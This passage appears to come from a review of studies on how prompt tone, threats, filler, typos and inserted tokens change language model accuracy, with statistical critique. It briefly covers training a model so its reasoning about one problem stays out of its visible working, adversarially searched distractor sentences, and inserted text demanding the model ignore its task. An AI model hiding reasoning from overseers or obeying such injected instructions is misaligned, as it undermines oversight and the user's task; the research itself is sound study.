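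The other levels differ in more than politeness. The three most polite prompts told the model that it didn't need to give reasons, but still allowed them, while the others forbade them. Writing out reasoning could improve an answer. It could also raise the score without doing so, because Yin and colleagues marked a reply correct if the right option number appeared anywhere in it. Llama-2-70B averaged 54.2% on the three prompts that allowed reasons and 50.7% on levels 2 to 5, so its higher score on the polite prompts may be partly due to being allowed to give reasons.

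GPT-4 did worst at level 3, which contains no insult. Its prompt included the phrase "must follow the order", where "order" could mean a command or the sequence of the options. Each level had only one wording for this task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of politeness from that of an awkward phrase.

The results in the other languages don't fit a simple preference for respect either. In Chinese, GPT-3.5 did worst with the rudest and the most polite prompts. In Japanese, it scored highest (52.0%) at level 2, a blunt command, and lowest (44.8%) at level 1. Yin and colleagues suggest that very polite Chinese prompts may lower scores because Chinese exam questions don't use polite requests, which would mean that familiar phrasing helps a model.

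They also asked the models to summarise news articles. Politeness had little effect on how closely the English summaries matched the reference versions, but did affect their length. GPT-4's summaries averaged 68 words at level 8 and 58 at level 2. The length instructions could explain this difference, because the level 8 prompt said the model didn't need to write more than two or three sentences, while the level 2 prompt said never to exceed that.

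### Two questions out of fifty

The best-known evidence in favour of rudeness comes from *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025). Dobariya and Kumar used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to write 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, and put a sentence in one of four tones before each question. One very polite version began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and one very rude version began "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The neutral version had no added sentence. GPT-4o had to reply with only the letter of its chosen option.

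Over ten runs, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose with rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts through 81.4%, 82.2% and 82.8% to 84.8% for very rude ones. The test had 50 questions, so the four-point gap between very polite and very rude prompts equals two questions. The model answered 40 or 41 questions correctly in each very polite run and 41 to 43 in each very rude one.

Dobariya and Kumar report a p-value of 0.0 for this difference, from a test that treats each of the ten runs as a separate observation. Because every run uses the same 50 questions, the test can show that GPT-4o would probably produce a similar gap if it answered those questions again, but not that rudeness helps on other questions.

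A test for other questions has to count the questions that changed. Suppose that two went from wrong to right under the rude wording and no others changed. If tone had no general effect, each changed question would be equally likely to move in either direction. The probability that all k changed questions move in the same direction is

p = 2 × (1/2)^k.

For k = 2, p is 0.5, so chance alone would produce such a result half the time. At least six questions would have to change, all in the same direction, for p to fall below 0.05. Deep Research also supplied the answer key, and errors in the key for two questions could change the results by as much as the reported effect.

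The result did not hold up when Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a longer paper also titled *Mind Your Tone*, reran the same questions in February 2026. GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones, so the gap had shrunk from four points to 0.4. The neutral prompts, previously in the middle, scored lowest, at 80.4%. OpenAI may have changed the hosted model, but the original difference of two questions was unlikely to be stable anyway. GPT-5-nano scored above 99% in every tone, so the questions were too easy to show much about that model.

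### Larger sets of questions

The same 2026 paper extended the experiment to 570 MMLU questions, ten from each of 57 subjects, and added flattering and threatening prompts. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Tone | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80.8% | 60.5% | 89.8% | 78.1% |
| Very polite | 81.0% | 72.6% | 90.0% | 80.3% |
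| Polite | 81.0% | 73.0% | 89.9% | 81.1% |
| Neutral | 81.3% | 70.9% | 89.4% | 82.4% |
| Rude | 81.0% | 72.5% | 90.3% | 79.8% |
| Very rude | 81.2% | 67.0% | 90.0% | 78.0% |
| Threatening | 79.3% | 64.2% | 90.7% | 71.2% |

Two of the models were clearly sensitive to these prompts. Flash-Lite gave effectively the same answers in every run, so Dobariya and Kumar tested its results question by question. Flattery, threats and very rude prompts significantly lowered its accuracy compared with the neutral prompts. For GPT-5-nano they again tested the results run by run, but its 11-point loss under threats is large enough to be significant across questions too. Even with the largest mathematically possible variation between questions, the average change would be more than 2.6 standard errors from zero.

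By contrast, threats raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 1.3 points, which is seven or eight questions out of 570. The paper reports this gain as significant across runs, but there is much weaker evidence that it would carry over to new questions.

Flash-Lite's results show how much the effect of tone can depend on the choice of questions. On the original 50 questions, the model scored 84% with neutral prompts and 92% with very rude ones. On the 570 questions, very rude prompts lowered its score by almost four points. The model and the kinds of prefix were the same in both tests, so the eight-point gain on the small set should not count as evidence that rudeness helps in general.

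Flattery and threats both lowered Flash-Lite's accuracy despite their opposite tones, and both used long prefixes. The paper's examples of flattery contain 24 and 31 words, while its ordinary polite prefixes contain five or six. Length and strange content could explain some of the loss, but the experiment didn't include an equally long neutral prefix to check this.

Dobariya and Kumar conjecture that emotional prompts switch models between modes of reasoning, and that threats trigger safety checks in GPT-5-nano and more intensive reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They acknowledge that these modes are speculative. Their main evidence is that Flash-Lite's response times varied by as much as 40% between tones, but this variation could have other causes. Counting the hidden reasoning tokens for each tone would be a more direct test.

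*Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) records token counts as well as accuracy. Over ten runs on 570 questions, GPT-4o averaged 88.6% accuracy with flattering prompts and 89.0% with rude ones, a difference of about two questions. The question set is more than eleven times the size of the original one.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six MMLU subjects. It used the same very polite and very rude prefixes as Dobariya and Kumar, plus a neutral version without a prefix. Its unit of analysis was better because it averaged ten runs for each question and calculated confidence intervals across questions, so the repeated runs did not inflate the sample size.

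Only 4 of the 54 comparisons within single subjects were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce two or three at the 5% level, and Cai and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. In three of the four, the model scored lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones. GPT-4o mini scored 3.1 points lower in philosophy, and Llama 4 Scout scored 3.2 points lower in philosophy and 1.9 lower in law.

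The fourth significant result complicates this, because in philosophy GPT-4o mini also scored 2.1 points lower with very polite prompts than with neutral ones. The gap between polite and rude prompts was not significant, so any extra sentence might have had a similar effect. The polite prefix is a useful control because, in the paper's example, it has the same number of words as the rude one.

Combining subjects gives narrower confidence intervals. Across the three humanities subjects, Llama 4 Scout scored 1.9 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 3.1 points. This difference would remain significant after correcting for all 18 combined comparisons. Llama also scored 1.4 points lower with very rude prompts than with very polite ones, so the drop probably isn't just due to adding a sentence. This is the paper's best evidence for an effect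 of rudeness, and the effect is small and in one model. Gemini showed no significant effect anywhere.

### Orders, threats and tips

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), at the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs, tested a milder contrast in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA, 100 times with each wording.

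They counted a question as passed if the model answered it correctly in at least 51, at least 90 or all of 100 attempts. At the lowest threshold, GPT-4o passed 4.0 percentage points more questions with the order than with "please", a difference that was not quite significant. On the same questions, GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern, passing 6.6 points fewer with the order, and this difference was significant. None of the differences at the higher thresholds was significant.

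Specifying the answer format made more difference than politeness. At the strictest threshold, the share of questions passed was 7 to 15 points higher with the standard prompt, which specified how to phrase the answer, than with the polite and commanding prompts. Those two scored almost the same as a prompt with the format instruction removed, so they probably lacked it too. A study that compared only the polite prompt with the standard one could easily have attributed the effect of the missing instruction to politeness.

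The average effects were small because large changes on individual questions mostly cancelled out. "Please" raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. With 100 attempts per condition, changes this large are very unlikely to be chance.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) later tested threats and rewards in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* They compared a baseline with eight variations, including threats to punch the model or kick a puppy and offers to tip it a thousand or a trillion dollars. They tested five models on GPQA Diamond and on 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, with 25 attempts per question.

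Each benchmark allowed 40 comparisons with the baseline, and about two of them would be significant by chance. The researchers found 5 significant differences on GPQA and 10 on MMLU-Pro, and 14 of the 15 came from two Gemini models. The content of the prompts suggests explanations for the excess other than fear or greed.

One variation was a mock email warning that the model would be shut down if it failed the question in any of 100 trials. It sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro because they responded to the email instead of answering the question. Another prompt, with a made-up story about a mother with cancer and a billion-dollar payment, raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by almost ten points. It also described the model as an academic expert and instructed it to accomplish the task fully, so these ordinary instructions may have caused the gain, rather than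 the emotional story.

Accuracy on single questions changed by as much as 36 points in this report. These changes are weaker evidence than the swings in the first report because each condition had only 25 attempts. With so few attempts, chance can produce differences of nearly 30 points on a question that a model gets right half the time.

### When style is part of the result

*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond accuracy on exam questions. The study collected 22,500 replies from five models to polite, direct and rude prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, and scored each reply on eight qualities, including clarity, depth and toxicity. Polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11%, but the best tone was polite or direct in English, deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish.

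These scores don't measure whether a reply is correct. A short, cool response to a rude user could lose marks for depth while giving the right answer, and someone might prefer it. The study is therefore evidence that models adjust their writing to the tone of a prompt, as a conversational system could be expected to do. It doesn't contradict the small effects on accuracy that Cai and colleagues found.

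*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested eight models that accept speech, on tasks with objective scoring. A language model reworded whole scripts to sound frustrated, which is closer to a tone rewrite than adding a prefix is. The frustrated wording did not harm performance, and a mildly frustrated voice made no difference. But none of the models reported frustration in the voice unless the words also expressed it. Stable accuracy can therefore mean that a model detected the tone and answered correctly anyway, or that it did not detect the tone. Most of the text studies don't check which happened.

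Irrelevant features of a message are harder to identify in medicine. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) tests how changing the gender, language style and format in patient descriptions affects treatment decisions. Language models and clinicians both judged whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic or needed further resources. The models changed their recommendations more than the clinicians did when gender or language style changed and the clinical content stayed the same.

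Exam questions don't need clinicians as a standard, but these recommendations do, because an anxious message might reasonably affect a doctor's judgement of how well someone will cope at home. Some change in the recommendation could therefore be appropriate. It is harder to defend a model that changes its advice more than clinicians do, but this difference in sensitivity doesn't by itself establish that the models' new recommendations were wrong.

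### Why the results point in different directions

The studies tested different kinds of rudeness. Dobariya and Kumar point out that their rudest prefix was milder than Yin and colleagues' "scum bag" prompt, which also contained a threat. Without that prompt, GPT-3.5's English scores ranged only from 57.1% to 60.0%, with no steady trend. Yin and colleagues' finding that impolite prompts often perform poorly therefore depends heavily on one extreme wording.

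Directness could explain some results in favour of ruder prompts. "Answer the question" is clearer than a courteous request full of qualifications, and GPT-3.5's better results with blunt commands in Japanese fit this. But directness doesn't explain the original result with 50 questions. The neutral prompt was the most direct, since it went straight from the shared instructions to the question, yet it scored lower than the very rude one. "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" isn't a direct request. One of the milder rude prefixes included "try to focus", which could work as ordinary advice.

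Wording matters even when the emotion is the same. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), encouragement raised accuracy by 2.2% when people wrote it and by 0.6% when a language model did. Angry additions written by people lowered accuracy by only 0.1%. If a study uses only one or two sentences per tone, its results can't separate the effect of the tone from the effect of those sentences.

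Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between models. The fine-tuned Llama-2-70B reacted much more strongly to insults than its base version did, and GPT-5-nano lost far more accuracy under threats than GPT-4o did, so there is no reason to expect one tone to work best for every model. But most of the large losses came from threats, abuse or extravagant flattery. Experiments with ordinary courtesy and rudeness mostly found differences of a few points or less. None of the text experiments whose models are identified included a leading model of 2026.

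### A design that would isolate tone

A better experiment would use polite, neutral and rude openings of equal length, followed by the same request. It would also test each version with and without a random word at the end. For the baker problem, the prompts could look like this.

| Tone | Opening | Request and question | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | I really appreciate your help. | Answer this question. A baker packs 6 boxes... | nothing, or "banana" |
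| Neutral | I now have another question. | Answer this question. A baker packs 6 boxes... | nothing, or "banana" |
| Rude | I really resent your stupidity. | Answer this question. A baker packs 6 boxes... | nothing, or "banana" |

Every opening has five words, and every request is equally direct. Two further conditions, the clean question with and without "banana", would show the effect of having any opening at all. Comparing the rude and neutral rows would then separate the effect of hostility from the effect of extra text. These effects are confounded in the toxicity gradient for single words and in most of the tone studies.

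Crossing tone with the random word would also show whether hostility makes a model more easily disturbed by irrelevant text. The measure for this is the interaction:

interaction = (rude with word − rude without) − (neutral with word − neutral without).

Suppose "banana" lowers accuracy by 1 point after a neutral opening and by 5 points after a rude one. The interaction is then −4 points. If "banana" lowers accuracy by 1 point after both openings, the interaction is zero, and any effect of rudeness simply adds to the effect of the word.

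The experiment would need many openings for each tone and many random words, with different combinations on different questions. The openings could follow *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), which limited each emotional addition to one sentence of five to eight words and excluded instructive words such as "clearly". Native speakers could rate the openings for politeness, as in the study by Yin and colleagues, and separately for directness. Researchers should also match the number of tokens.

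The results from Cai and colleagues make it possible to estimate how many questions this would take. In philosophy, the difference between neutral and very rude prompts had a standard deviation of about 21 points from question to question. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the 5% level, the required number of questions is roughly

n = (2.8 × 21 / d)².

Detecting a 2-point difference this reliably requires about 860 questions. With 50 questions, the smallest detectable difference is about 8 points, twice the gap that Dobariya and Kumar first reported. Testing the interaction means comparing two differences, so it would need about twice as many questions, or roughly 1,700 for a 2-point effect.

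Experimenters should let models answer freely, and should separately count refusals and replies that address only the insult. Once the effect of tone alone is clear, they could ask the same questions in fully rewritten polite and rude prompts, which are closer to how people write. Any further difference would come from the grammar, vocabulary and directness that were the same in the matched versions.

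## Comparisons with filler, meaningless tokens and misspellings

Adding the word "banana" to a question lengthens the prompt, inserts text at a particular position and gives the model something odd to interpret, but leaves the original words intact. A misspelling damages one of the original words and adds almost no length. Comparing several kinds of change on the same questions can show which of these properties lowers accuracy.

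### Filler and typing errors

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares filler with two kinds of typing error. The filler consisted of phrases such as "um" and "you know" at natural pauses. Keyboard errors replaced a character with one next to it on the keyboard, as in "expkains", and letter swaps exchanged two adjacent characters, as in "meltde". In the main comparison, one word in ten contained a single typing error.

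The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and 1,000 questions per benchmark. They repeated each test three times with different samples of questions and changes. These are the average scores on GSM8K.

| Model | Clean | Filler | Keyboard errors | Letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 84.0% | 70.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 80.2% | 72.9% | 58.6% |
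| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 70.9% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 37.8% | 27.6% | 20.1% |

The clean scores are far higher than those small models reached with one-token answers, so these models evidently wrote out their working. The tiny effect of filler is therefore consistent with the results of the free-form rerun of the single-word experiment.

The pattern was similar on three other benchmarks, which test reading comprehension, physical common sense and the choice of a plausible continuation. Filler lowered the score by at most 1.9 points across the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. When the researchers tripled the rate of changes, the largest loss from filler was 1.5 points, while letter swaps reduced Qwen3.5-9B's GSM8K score to 16.3%. With typing errors at this rate, all four models scored between 45% and 54% on the common-sense benchmark, about what guessing would achieve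 with two options per question.

Filler is an imperfect stand-in for a random word because, like "please", it is common in ordinary messages, and it has no topic that could seem relevant. These results show that a little extra text can be harmless, but not whether an out-of-place noun is equally harmless.

### A control for length

Typing errors also lengthen a prompt slightly, because misspelt words split into more tokens. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test, using Llama-3.1-8B and 500 GSM8K questions, in which neutral padding words added as many tokens as the errors did.

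| Condition | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 69.4% |
| Filler | 63 | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 66.2% |
| Keyboard errors | 62 | 64.2% |
| Letter swaps | 62 | 68.2% |

Neutral padding is the closest condition here to a random word, and it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, or 16 questions. If the two scores came from separate samples of questions, the 95% margin on their difference would be about 6 points, so the gap would not exceed chance. Both conditions used the same questions, however, which allows a sharper test. If b questions went from right to wrong with padding and c went from wrong to right, the statistic is

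z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Here b − c is 16, so z exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 only if no more than 66 questions changed in total. The accuracy scores alone don't show whether that was the case. The result is compatible with both no effect and a loss of several points.

The comparison between padding and errors is even weaker. The model answered only ten fewer questions correctly with keyboard errors than with padding, and ten more with letter swaps than with padding. In the main experiment, the same errors, at the same rate and in the same model, had lowered the score by 18.0 and 27.8 points. In the control they lowered it by 5.2 and 1.2 points, so the control reproduced little of the drop it was supposed to explain.

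A regression gives better evidence against length as the cause. It covers 4,160 cases in which a model answered the clean question correctly, and estimates the probability p that typing errors made the answer wrong:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + β₁ × fragmentation + β₂ × extra tokens.

An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 2.84, with the number of extra tokens held constant. Extra tokens did not raise the odds once the regression included fragmentation. The estimated effect of fragmentation is large, but the cases are probably not fully independent because they come from repeated tests at several error rates.

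Fragmentation doesn't always do harm, though. In a test of Llama-3.3-70B on 100 GSM8K questions, letter swaps lowered accuracy from 95% to 79%. Character confusions common in scanned text, at their higher rate, caused three times as much fragmentation as the swaps, yet accuracy was 93%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models have often seen the pieces that scanning errors produce, and relate the harm from other errors to changes in the model's attention. Replacing words with homophones caused no fragmentation and left accuracy at 93% to 94%.

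### Damage to the words that matter

Where the misspellings fell mattered more than how much text they damaged. Zhu and colleagues took problems from GSM-IC, a set of arithmetic problems that each contain an irrelevant sentence, and swapped letters in either that sentence or an equally long part that the solution needed. Across four models, damage to the irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from a gain of 1.2 to a loss of 6.2. Damage to the needed part lowered it by 21.0 points. If the oddity of the misspelled words alone had caused the errors, accuracy would have fallen by similar amounts in both cases.

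Letter swaps caused more errors when they hit a number, making the models fail 77% of the GSM8K problems they had solved in clean form, compared with 33% otherwise.

Some of these errors aren't failures of the model. A swap inside a number changes the correct answer, as when the baker's 6 boxes became 60, but the scoring program still uses the old answer. The model can't infer the original number from the altered text.

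The 33% figure shows that altered numbers are only part of the explanation. Some of those flips could come from changes to other essential words, and some from the ordinary instability of greedy decoding. The corresponding flip rate for filler would help separate these causes.

### GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning

Zhu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each benchmark, once with reasoning switched off and once with high reasoning effort. The average clean scores were almost equal, at 90.8% and 90.5%. The table shows how many percentage points the scores changed when one word in ten contained an error.

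| Benchmark | Keyboard, no reasoning | Keyboard, reasoning | Swaps, no reasoning | Swaps, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (reading) | −11 | −19 | −1 | −3 |
| PIQA (common sense) | −16 | −8 | −7 | −1 |
| HellaSwag (continuation) | −6 | −23 | +3 | −8 |
| GSM8K | −4 | −9 | −15 | −23 |
| Average | −9.3 | −14.7 | −5.0 | −8.7 |

Reasoning clearly didn't remove the effect of typing errors, but the evidence for the paper's conclusion that it amplifies the damage is weak. With keyboard errors, the extra loss with reasoning was 22 answers out of 400, and 17 of them came from HellaSwag. On PIQA, reasoning halved the loss. If the four scores behind the comparison came from separate samples, the 95% margin of error on the extra loss would be about 7 percentage points, more than the observed 5.5.

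Letter swaps hurt GPT-5.4 far more on GSM8K than elsewhere. Altered numbers could explain this, since a strong model can usually recover "melted" from "meltde" but can't recover the original number from an altered one. The test had no filler condition, so it provides no direct evidence about how stray words affect GPT-5.4.

A low score on clean problems can hide the damage done by changing the prompt. Without written working, GPT-4o, an older model, solved 42% of the clean GSM8K problems and 40% of those with letter swaps. When it wrote out its steps, it solved 90% and 70%. It seemed stable without written working because it had fewer correct answers to lose, as with the open models in the one-token experiment.

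### Meaningless tokens and their position

Unlike misspellings, a meaningless string of slashes leaves the question intact. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) placed strings like this between the system prompt, which contains general instructions, and the question. Average accuracy over five runs on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose in all six models tested, by 0.3 to 2.6 points.

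They then varied the position. The scores match those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in their other tests.

| Position of the meaningless tokens | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 72.4% |
| Before the system prompt | 69.6% |
| Between the system prompt and the question | 75.0% |
| At a random place in the input | 51.2% |
| At the very end | 0.0% |

The model scored zero because its input ended with a string of slashes, and it continued the string instead of solving the problem. More slashes are a reasonable continuation of such an input. The model did not attempt the mathematics, so the score does not measure its ability to solve the problems.

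The same process could occur with a single random word at the end of a question, though much less strongly. This may help explain why words at the end did the most harm in some models in the single-word experiment under one-token scoring.

The fall to 51.2% when tokens are inserted at a random place is probably due both to the extra tokens and to the broken syntax, as in "How banana many rolls".

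The improvement from inserting a string before the question is less certain than these losses. The gain of 2.6 points amounts to 13 problems out of 500, and it depended on the length and type of string. In tests with up to 70 inserted tokens, Shi, Wan and colleagues found that scores fluctuated at short lengths and fell sharply when the string was too long. They also tested strings of slashes and of question marks at several lengths and reported the best result for each character. Even the best string of question marks lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 63.6% to 58.2%.

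Choosing the string length that scores best on the test questions makes an improvement look larger than it is. If strings of ten different lengths have no real effect and each score has independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. A fair test would choose the length on one set of problems and measure the improvement on another.

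Repeating the word "he" 55 times before the question also raised performance, so the effect doesn't require punctuation. According to Shi, Wan and colleagues, unrelated sentences can lower performance even though repeated tokens raise it. They attribute this to varied, meaningful text changing the model's internal representation of the question more than repetition does. If so, repeating the word "banana" could do less harm than a single sentence about bananas, although the study didn't test this.

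### Filler between the question and the answer

Extra tokens can also go after the question, inside the model's reply. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tests whether meaningless text in this position can help models that aren't allowed to write out their reasoning. For each question, the researchers supplied a fixed sequence of filler tokens followed by "Answer:", and the model had to answer immediately. Ten worked examples used the same format.

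Counting from 1 to 100 in this position raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on multiplying four-digit numbers from 71.8% to 81.8%. On arithmetic with several steps, its score rose from 45.8% to 57.0%. Each test had 1,000 problems, so either gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The tokens may allow more computation before the model answers, though Baherwani and colleagues don't attribute the whole improvement to this.

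Other models responded differently. Counting raised DeepSeek V3.2's multiplication score by 7.3 points, but GPT-5.2 scored 2.3 points lower and GLM-5 3.0 points lower. Both drops could be due to chance, because the paper's margins match one standard error, and 95% margins would be about twice as wide.

The content of the filler mattered a lot for Qwen3.5-397B. When the researchers ran the model on their own computers, it solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems without filler.

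| Filler of about 100 tokens | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | +1.5 |
| Ellipses | +1.4 |
| Digits of pi | +1.2 |
| Counting | −1.4 |
| Square numbers | −9.8 |
| Random numbers | −16.0 |
| The word "pause", repeated | −78.9 |
| Names of colours | −90.4 |
| Names of animals | −90.6 |

The three small gains are too close to the margin of error to show that these sequences help, especially since they were the best of 17 kinds of filler. The collapse with word lists is beyond doubt, but it came from the model abandoning the short answer format, not from worse multiplication. After a list of animals, the model produced long outputs. When animal names made up at least a quarter of the filler, the outputs were so long that the server timed out.

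The result doesn't generalise even to closely related models. Animal names improved Qwen3-235B's performance at counting variables in code, and none of the 17 kinds of filler harmed Claude Opus 4.5. How the researchers ran the model also made a difference. Through a commercial service, Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% without filler and 99.2% with counting as filler.

The filler's position had almost the opposite effect from the one in the study of slashes. Repeating "pause" after the question raised Claude Opus 4.5's multiplication score by 8.9 points, while repeating it before the question changed the score by only 1.6. But the tasks were different. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had to continue from a string of slashes, whereas Claude's prompt had "Answer:" after the filler and included ten examples. Filler after the question does less harm when the text following it makes clear what the model should write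 next.

Baherwani and colleagues also replaced part of a model's own written reasoning. They trained Qwen3-235B to solve two GSM8K problems in one reply, with a reward that discouraged it from discussing the second problem in its working for the first. Accuracy on the second problem was 96.5%. Removing the working for the first problem lowered this to 94.4%, but replacing that working with a single random token restored accuracy completely. The model had come to rely on having some text there, whatever it was. This is a narrow result from one specially trained model.

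### Synonyms and other changes to wording

Replacing words with synonyms keeps the spelling correct and avoids most of the fragmentation that typing errors cause, but it still lowered scores in the study by Kostić and colleagues. On general knowledge, synonyms lowered scores much more than rearranged sentences did, though results on two other tasks make this difference less clear.

On SQuAD, where the model must find an answer in a passage, synonyms lowered the average score for overlap with the correct answer by 3.38 points, and changes in sentence structure lowered it by 2.72. On a test of medical guidelines, the losses were 1.25 and 0.54 points out of 50, respectively. The researchers told the rewriting model not to change the answer text in the SQuAD passages. They did not protect the general knowledge options in this way, and in one option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit".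 This could be one reason why the gap between the effects of synonyms and sentence structure was so much smaller on SQuAD, although the tasks differ in other ways.

Kostić and colleagues also found that synonyms reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions more in larger models, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and accuracy loss. This is partly a floor effect, because the smallest model scored 13.3% on the original questions and had little accuracy to lose. On SQuAD, where even small models mostly scored higher, the correlation was −0.47, so larger models tended to lose less.

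*Brittlebench* tests more kinds of prompt changes on a common set of benchmarks. Some changes affect the words, such as typos, missing function words, split or merged words and extra spaces. Others put spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, or add context such as personas and emotional phrases. The figures are losses in percentage points across six multiple-choice benchmarks, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

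| Model | Changes to words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Changes to words substantially harmed performance in every model, which fits the results for typing errors. Padding and added context, the categories closest to an insertion, harmed the two commercial models much less than Llama-3.1-8B. In two large open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos grew, but often remained stable as more spaces and blank lines were added. Adding more quotation marks caused sharper falls.

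*Brittlebench* also divides the variation in a model's answers into two parts. If p is the share of wordings under which the model answers a given question correctly, then

total variance = variance of p across questions + average of p(1 − p).

The second term is zero when the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and grows when the wording changes the result. The brittleness score is this term's share of the total. It was about half for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

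This score can overstate sensitivity to wording. The researchers acknowledge that the second term may include ordinary sampling variation, because each prompt ran only once. Guessing also inflates this term. If a model guessed afresh among four options under each wording, its p would be about 0.25 on every question, and nearly all the variance would fall in the second term. GPQA's high brittleness could therefore partly reflect limited capability, if the models are guessing on questions they can't answer.

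A finer test increases the strength of each change step by step. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, expanded 100 arithmetic problems into 4,473 tests with up to five levels of severity. The changes included paraphrases, typing noise, formatting, irrelevant sentences and longer contexts. A model reaches its collapse point at the lowest level where

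accuracy at that level < 0.8 × clean accuracy.

By this measure, the stronger of the four models were robust to changes in wording, spelling and format. GPT-4o mini collapsed under added context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled well. But a model with 95% clean accuracy could lose 18 points without counting as collapsed, so these results are compatible with many of the losses in the other studies.

For most types of change, Golsefid measured severity by the proportion of characters altered. By that measure, adding "banana" to the baker problem scores about 0.04, while changing 6 boxes to 8 scores about 0.01, even though only the second change alters the correct answer. Golsefid's tests exclude changed numbers for this reason, but the example shows why the amount of altered text is a poor guide to likely harm.

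Performance collapsed in all four models when the added text contained conflicting instructions, such as a demand to ignore the original task. Unlike "banana", such text is relevant to what the model should do, so a wrong answer may result from following the wrong instruction, not from an arithmetic error.

### Why selected sentences show a worst case

Some experiments search for additions that cause errors. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) used an automated search to find short additions that made DeepSeek V3 fail mathematics problems, then tried successful ones on the stronger model DeepSeek R1. One of these, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. When errors are rare, doubling them has little effect on accuracy. For example, a rise in errors from 2% to 4% would lower accuracy by only two percentage points.

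The search kept the remark about cats because it caused errors, even though it looks like a random sentence. Suppose that one sentence in a hundred lowers accuracy by 10 points and the others have no effect. A perfect search would find the sentence that causes the 10-point loss, while a sentence drawn at random would lower accuracy by an average of 0.1 points. The 10-point figure matters to someone defending a model against an attacker, who can choose the sentence, and the 0.1-point figure describes the average effect of stray text that a user pastes in by accident.

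Chance can exaggerate the worst case further. If researchers tested each of the hundred sentences on a separate set of 100 questions, using a model that is 90% accurate, each score would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. Even if none of the sentences had any effect, the worst score would fall about 7.5 points below the true accuracy. Retesting that sentence on new questions would remove this error, but even if the sentence still did harm, it would not be typical of the hundred.

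The averages in *Brittlebench* involve a milder form of selection. For each group of changes, the table above uses the change that lowered scores most on each benchmark. Measured this way, changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points. In a separate analysis of typos, missing function words and extra spaces, which were the most harmful changes to words overall, the average loss was 2.8 points, or 2.4 when the model wrote out its reasoning.

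To estimate the effect of a typical stray word, researchers need to draw words at random from a list fixed in advance and report the average effect across all of them.

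## Repeated runs and changes on single questions

Averaging over many words and questions measures how much stray text lowers accuracy overall, but not how often it changes the result on a particular question, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models factual questions and mathematics problems in their original wording and in several paraphrases. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions, the result under the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings.

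Not all of these differences are flips, because a model could also decline to answer the factual questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5 was right 9.1% of the time with the original wording and 6.8% of the time by majority across wordings. So at most 15.9% of the questions, the sum of the two, could have gained or lost a correct answer. The reported mismatch is 21.8%, so at least 5.9% of the questions must have moved between a wrong answer and no answer.

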